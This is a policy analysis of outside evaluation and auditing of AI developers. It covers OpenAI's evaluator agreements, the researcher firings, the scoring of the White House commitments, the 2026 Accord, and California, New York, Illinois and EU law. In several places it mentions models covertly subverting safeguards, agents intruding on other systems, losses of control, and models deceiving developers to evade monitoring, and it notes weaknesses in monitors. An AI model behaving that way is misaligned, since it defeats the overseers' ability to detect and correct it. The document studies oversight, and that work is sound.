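According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, that it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work involving an outside evaluator. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when their staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack.

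OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. A week later the company dismissed them. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

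Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The three had also warned colleagues about new model designs that could be more capable but harder to understand.

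OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what that breach was. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

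Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential designs while trying to get a safety problem examined. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observed that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Their belief is evidence of the company's reputation but not of what was in the messages.

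Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff have good reason to be careful about what they say to evaluators. This is a loss, because an evaluator often depends on employees to mention things it would not have known to ask about.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines descriptions from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements.

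| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the company's monitors detect it | One training run; the test of monitors is only provisionally agreed |
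| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Will not study how the results affect release decisions until 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and logs, and send its own queries to intermediate versions of models. This access covers only the models, periods and claims that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on, and OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

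Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn that a safeguard is weak without seeing the evidence, though Apollo can say how a redaction limits what they can judge. Anthropic's terms list the kinds of information the company may remove, whereas OpenAI's "confidential information" could cover most of what an AI company knows.

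Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors, Apollo might confirm this from the training logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, but Apollo may not have access to the logs it needs. If the engineer's training run falls outside the agreed models or dates, only OpenAI can make the finding publishable.

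OpenAI had already tried embedding evaluators on a small scale. Mint reports that in October the company disclosed a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. According to METR's *Updates*, one person from each organisation spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

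### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

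Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

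The critics are right about Altman's promise, since ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House agreement that OpenAI cited in its announcement, but not Altman's stronger pledge, which the announcement did not mention. He still welcomed the programme because OpenAI had picked credible evaluators and acted voluntarily. METR is also free, within limits, to decide what to look for in the selected training run and how.

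### What each arrangement permits

| Arrangement | Reviewing the argument | Re-measuring figures | Ruling on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports up to May 2026 | Yes | Very little, apart from METR's own tests of the models | No |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Yes | Probably, except where it needs customer data or architecture | Can publish an opinion, but not a binding one |
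| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, for one chapter | Only within a narrow investigation | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, for four claims | Yes, within the agreed models and periods | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Not its main task | Yes, for one training run | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, on whether the tests are sufficient | Unclear | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Measures what happens inside models | No |

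METR's position at Anthropic goes furthest. Someone with the same access as the company's own risk staff could reread the 16 survey replies or recheck the ratings behind the 26% figure. Six people working there for months might also reach something like the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes measuring how much automation is speeding up progress inside a company, which would test Anthropic's statement that it has not reached its doubling threshold.

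METR could also say publicly that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy, as Amodei's promise to let outsiders verify safety commitments implies. But the published terms give METR no power to impose a consequence.

METR has also made assessments that did not start from a developer's own argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how they monitored AI. This access let METR re-measure some capabilities, but each company controlled which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

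### Money and staff

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, so it does not have the Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest. Donors fund it instead, and METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give METR access to their models and free use of them, and it cannot do much of this work without that access. A company that disliked a review could decline to renew the access, which would hurt METR more than losing a fee.

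Mowshowitz notes that The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. He leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives, but says its work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

Outside review is limited more by people than by money. Apollo's six researchers working for four months provide 24 person-months for four difficult claims. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run. It also published reviews of two further sections of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. If METR has a blind spot, such as trusting a certain kind of test too much, it could affect the checks at both companies.

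Working at both companies also makes METR a target for thieves. METR says attackers stole a key to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, but it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The companies and evaluators have discussed a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would be a reasonable precaution for individual researchers, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to leave one of the two companies, and few other evaluators have the experience to replace it.

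## White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

In 2023, AI companies each made eight commitments to the White House, but nobody named an evaluator or set up a way to monitor compliance. Outside researchers later had to create their own measure, which they applied only to what the companies had published.

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

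It was unclear which models the commitments covered. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If a company released a model that beat its own previous best but not GPT-4, all the commitments would apply to it under the September wording but not under the July wording.

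### How researchers scored the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all 16 companies on each. For example, they turned the commitment on social-risk research into four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams.

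The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gathered each company's main documents by hand, used an AI search service to find more, and checked the pages it returned. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, or four points. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

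The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, not the weights in a scoring rule). A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. That average is about eight of the 48 available points, so the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned roughly half of the 15 points available to them.

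When scorers disagreed, the researchers developed more specific criteria. They had no stake in the result, so this is less worrying than a company adjusting its own severity weights after seeing its incidents. But a company signing in 2023 could not have known exactly what would earn a point.

### The same answers under other weights

Counting every indicator equally gives some commitments much more influence than others. The table's last column shows what one indicator would be worth if each of the eight commitments counted equally instead.

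| Commitment | Indicators | Share of the published score | Points per indicator if commitments count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 10% | 4.2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 13% | 3.1 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 10% | 4.2 |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 2 | 7% | 6.3 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 13% | 3.1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 23% | 1.8 |
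| Research on social risks | 4 | 13% | 3.1 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10% | 4.2 |

OpenAI missed five indicators. If all five concerned public reporting, weighting the commitments equally would raise its score from 83% to 91%. If it missed both indicators on vulnerabilities and three from the commitments that have three each, the same weighting would lower its score to 75%. Someone who knows only the headline score can't narrow the range beyond 75% to 91%.

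Apple earned no points for model weight security, so leaving out that commitment would raise its score from 13% to 15% (four points out of 27). Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories largely do not develop models, which could justify leaving the commitment out for those companies. Leaving it out for every company would raise the average only from 53% to about 57%, so it accounts for little of the overall shortfall.

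Someone who worries most about model theft might instead want model weight security to count for more. Meta scored at least 60% overall but zero on that commitment. If it counted for half of the total, Meta would score at most 50%, even with full marks on everything else.

### Why missing disclosure is not proof of a broken promise

A score of zero on an indicator means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full without earning a point for them.

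Some companies also had good reasons not to disclose what they do. A company that describes how it detects employees stealing secrets could help them evade it, and it may not be free to release information shared with a government. The 17% figure for model weight security is therefore especially poor evidence of what the companies actually do.

The average would have been the same 53% whether the companies had kept 80% of their promises and documented two thirds of what they did, or had kept 53% and documented everything, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

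The scores can also be too high. Each point relies on a company's own account, which no independent party confirmed, and a company that tested a model briefly can earn the same point as one that tested it for months. The share of promises the companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

The scores also don't show which actions the companies took because of the commitments. Some would probably have paid outsiders to report security flaws anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did and what they changed. They also want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

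Wang and colleagues justified scoring companies on disclosure by pointing out that the companies had made their promises in public and spoken in favour of transparency. That is a fair reason to publish the scores, but "53% disclosed" would summarise them more accurately than "53% complied".

### What developers promise about audits

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined what companies had promised, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 developers' safety policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

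These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's 83% for the 2023 commitments, because a company that promises almost nothing can keep every promise and still score close to zero for the quality of its policy.

Promises of independent checks were particularly weak. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also 0%. Better promises were possible, because a company that matched the strongest competitor on each governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance, against a median of 20%.

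An audit of procedure, like the one G42 promised, can make a developer's safety record look much better than it is. Suppose a developer's policy says that staff must review every alert about its agents within a day. The agents take 1,000 harmful actions, the monitor raises an alert for 600 of them, and staff review 594 of those alerts in time. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the policy reports 99% compliance, while one who also finds the 400 actions that the monitor missed reports that staff reviewed only 59% of the harmful actions in time.

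The frameworks rarely state a result that an auditor can test. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk the developer will accept, and their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. An auditor can confirm that a company held the required meeting before a release, but not that the risk was low enough.

Companies also change their promises. SaferAI's researchers found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. Outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of its changes with reasons. In July 2026, a third-party review found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

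A developer can make compliance easier by weakening its promise. The invented developer in the first section promised a 40% cut in harm and achieved 16% on the stricter scale, before any correction for missed incidents. If it had lowered the promise to 15% before the end of the year, it could have truthfully said it had met its commitment. Anyone who scores compliance over several years therefore has to keep the original text and score the company against both the original and the revised versions.

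### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page plan. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. President Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple signed only the 2023 commitments.

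The 2023 commitments listed actions such as testing models and marking AI-generated content. The Accord mostly covers who should check a company's controls, in what it calls four layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | How good "robust" controls must be, and whether a single intrusion breaks the promise |
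| Internal team | To make sure that the controls work and that staff fix problems | How quickly staff must fix them |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, and what criteria they apply |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What they must do after a bad report |

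Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review explains that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not require companies to publish the audit reports. The 2023 commitments included one on public reporting, which gave Wang and colleagues something to score. If the signatories keep their audits private, outsiders may have even less information for judging compliance than they had for the 2023 commitments.

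### The dates set in December

On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines. Musk's company appears in the White House's list as SpaceX rather than xAI. CNA (2026) reports these dates from the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
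- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

None of these dates had arrived by 4 December 2026, so no company had yet met or missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That is fair because the original text had no dates, so a company could have postponed its audit indefinitely without breaking its commitment.

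Most of the deadlines still concern steps rather than results. For example, a company that hires an auditor by December 31 will have met that deadline even if the auditor is bad. The process for internal controls is the only item the companies specifically agreed to announce, so outsiders might have to ask each company whether it has met the other deadlines.

The deadlines in the December statement mention only an auditor, while the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators working in their offices, so whether they need a separate auditor depends on which text applies. An evaluator does not have to conclude whether a company has complied.

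The board committee's deadline is the same day as the deadline for minimum standards. A committee could therefore meet on time in mid-January, before the company has finished the standards, and might have very little compliance to examine in its first review.

### What a compliance determination would need

Suppose a signatory's agents enter other organisations' systems without permission 20 times in one year and five times in the next. The company promised to ensure that its models do not do this, so even one intrusion could count as a breach. But the Accord also calls for controls that identify and resolve problems promptly, which implies that some problems will occur. If staff noticed all five intrusions within an hour and stopped them, the company could reasonably claim that it had kept its promise.

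The Accord lacks four things that would settle the matter. It does not specify a figure for companies to report, such as intrusions per million agent tasks. It sets no threshold, so nobody knows whether a rate of five would be acceptable. It gives the auditor no criteria, and it gives no one the authority to decide between the company's interpretation and a critic's.

Of the four, the audit criteria get the most attention from critics. The third layer checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A monitor designed to read 10% of an agent's sessions operates as intended if it reads 10%. The text also allows an auditor to compare the controls with the Accord's aim of preventing unauthorised access, which would be a much harder test.

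The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may eventually write some criteria themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company could therefore pass a different test.

Desai (2026) makes the same point in *Schellman CEO*. She argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. She wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications for assessors, require them to disclose conflicts of interest and have someone independent review their work. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the gap she describes is plain from the text.

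Some ready-made criteria are starting to appear. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A signatory could adopt something like this in January but would still need to choose a threshold.

### The case for flexibility

Supporters think the lack of detail is an advantage, because a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may last much longer than a rule that prescribes how to build a model, which could be obsolete within a year. The libertarian Cato Institute praises the Accord for letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing, which it says avoids common pitfalls of regulation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord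 "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in the technology.

Part of this argument is strong. If the Accord had set a limit of 40 hours on METR's time horizon, nobody could have reliably checked whether a model exceeded it, because METR's tasks gave unreliable values above 16 hours. A fixed number can also encourage a company to improve the number rather than the safety of its models. The signatories left room for firmer rules later by acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

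But much of what is missing doesn't depend on how fast AI changes. The signatories could say who decides whether a company has complied, and whether the public sees the auditor's conclusion, without mentioning any technology. The mortgage settlement let the banks choose which borrowers to help, but it still fixed the credit rates and the penalty in advance. Letting companies choose their own auditors is also a doubtful advantage, because plants in Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors got many false reports.

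The Cato Institute asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", and whether a positive audit would protect a company from legal action. It also points out that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that might later apply to them.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Some supporters argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking its promises, because the companies made them in public. The Cato Institute says this gives the government enough power to deal with bad actors even though the Accord is voluntary.

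The argument is most convincing for specific statements of fact. If a company falsely told customers that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could check the statement against the company's contracts. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

It would be much harder to bring a case over "robust" controls, because the company could say that nobody had defined the word. A company that says it "will aim to" hold a committee meeting has not lied if it tries and fails. And if a company openly abandoned the Accord, its later statements would be truthful, so the FTC would have less to accuse it of. This route is therefore better for catching false claims of compliance than for punishing non-compliance itself.

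The FTC seems willing to bring deception cases. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false statements about them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is also investigating several leading AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives.

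The FTC's independence is in doubt. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, which is working with the signatories to carry out the Accord while the FTC investigates some of the industry's leading companies. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, told ABC News that people should take the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson has said that Trump calls the shots at the agency, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*. Khan criticized big technology companies while in office and wants Congress to legislate instead.

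The FTC could make the most difference if a case ended in a settlement or court order, because the order could supply the definitions, the monitor and the penalty that the Accord lacks. The administration may not want that outcome. In its AI plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review its existing orders and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

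## Reporting and audit duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

State and European laws already contain some of what the White House Accord lacks, including penalties and officials who can seek them. But these laws mostly make developers report on themselves. Of the three states, only Illinois will require an independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028. In the EU, companies that follow an official code of practice normally have outsiders test a model before release, with two broad exceptions.

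| Law | Main reports | Recipient | Weighting rule | Independent check | Who decides on a breach | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, internal risk summaries, critical incidents within 15 days | Public for the first two, state emergency office for the rest | None | None required | Court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2026 |
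| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Public and a state financial regulator | None | None required | Court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Public, state emergency agency and attorney general | None | Yearly audit | Court, if the attorney general sues | 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
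| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework, model report, serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office | None | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026.

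SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety policy, called a framework, that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

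Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance through a cyberattack that a model carries out without supervision. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office is not required to test their accuracy.

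SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban can therefore apply even to an accurate raw figure if it is materially misleading. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't cover figures on other harms, such as OpenAI's estimates of users in mental distress. A separate California law, SB 243, covers some reporting on suicide.

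The 10²⁶ threshold may exclude many current models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the state counts computation as Anthropic does, Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report for those models, although it does so voluntarily. The threshold may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

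### Which incidents the states will hear about

A frontier developer in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
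- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories. In effect, the definition gives every event a weight of one or zero. The invented developer in the first section had 510 incidents in its second year, including 20 serious ones. If those 20 cost customers money but injured nobody, and no agent deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes, the developer would report none of them.

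The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold for reporting is, because there is no public sign that OpenAI's agents injured anyone or did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's duty to report the attack would therefore probably depend on the fourth category, which covers whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much that raised catastrophic risk. California says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control, but these would count under the third category only if somebody was hurt.

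The public will see only anonymised totals, not the individual reports. California's emergency office must publish the totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The totals will not show which developer had an incident, or how many tasks its agents carried out without one.

### New York's faster clock

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced most of the text. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* imposes almost the same duties as SB 53. The codified version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

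New York's largest change to reporting is the deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident after it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. A company could argue that discovery happens only when its investigation ends, but New York's wording leaves less room for that delay.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office in proportional shares and must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. The office must review incident reports, but the act does not provide for a yearly audit. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

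Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the act's main addition to the earlier laws. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

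The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its section on frameworks and transparency. The report must also explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

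The act does not define substantial compliance, so the auditor has no rule for deciding how much a single failure counts. For example, a developer might follow its framework for nine models but skip a required test on the tenth, which is the most capable. It would have complied for 90% of its models, but the tenth could account for most of the risk.

An auditor could still check some raw figures. The section under audit bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has good reason to compare a published test result with the records behind it. The company must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The act does not expressly mention running the model or interviewing staff, and a company may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

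The audit required by the act does not cover its section on incident reports. An auditor would examine whether the company follows its framework for identifying incidents, but would not have to confirm that it reported each one within 72 hours. Yet Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires an independent audit of incident reporting as well.

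The public may wait a long time for an audit's findings because the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. It only requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2028, hires its auditor that December and receives the report the following April. The public would see the findings in May 2029, 16 months after the release.

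The attorney general may not see the full audit report either. The act gives state officials access to a version that the developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed. But when deciding whether to sue, the attorney general would start with a report that the possible defendant had edited. In a lawsuit, the state could presumably ask a court to order the full version.

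### Who may be the auditor

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have people with experience in frontier AI safety. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it has a way to collect money for a central pool that could pay state-assigned auditors.

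The act also leaves a gap in protection for employees who want to help an auditor. It protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors among those recipients. California's law likewise does not list outside evaluators. Other whistleblower laws may protect these employees, but they would have to consult a lawyer before having the kind of frank conversation that METR's reviews have relied on.

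Two newer California laws, which CIO Dive reported the governor signed in September 2026, deal with auditors in more detail but do not require anyone to hire one. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls that a company needs for compliance with state law.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must report the scope and results of its work, whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, and what the auditor could not examine. Knowing what was not examined would help readers judge an audit like EY's for Meta, which covered calculations but not labelling. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

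The law forbids auditors to assess systems or controls they helped design, which is one of the risks Desai saw in the White House Accord. It also bars anyone from auditing work they were materially responsible for as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job at the company for 12 months after an audit. In the final version, they may not seek or accept one during the audit, but can start negotiating the day after it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

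It is unclear whether this law covers evaluators such as METR and Apollo. An evaluator that checks whether Anthropic follows its published framework is assessing controls that SB 53 requires, so it probably has to register, but one that only measures what a model can do probably does not.

The other law, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated skill in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The process could produce the common audit criteria that no law in force supplies, though the companies will help to write them.

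Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, accurately called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The framework is optional, since the law states that it does not require any developer to undergo an audit. A developer's main incentive may come from lawsuits, because a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit to the framework's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

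### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so the EU rules probably cover many models that the state laws do not.

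Companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a July 2025 document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk.

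Under that chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and gives the evaluation results behind that view. If the company is acting in good faith, it may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The public gets at most a summary, but the AI Office receives the reports unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. It therefore sees more than Illinois' attorney general is entitled to see.

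In addition to running its own tests, the company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The company makes that comparison, partly from benchmark scores. The second applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few evaluators are available, companies could need the second exception fairly often.

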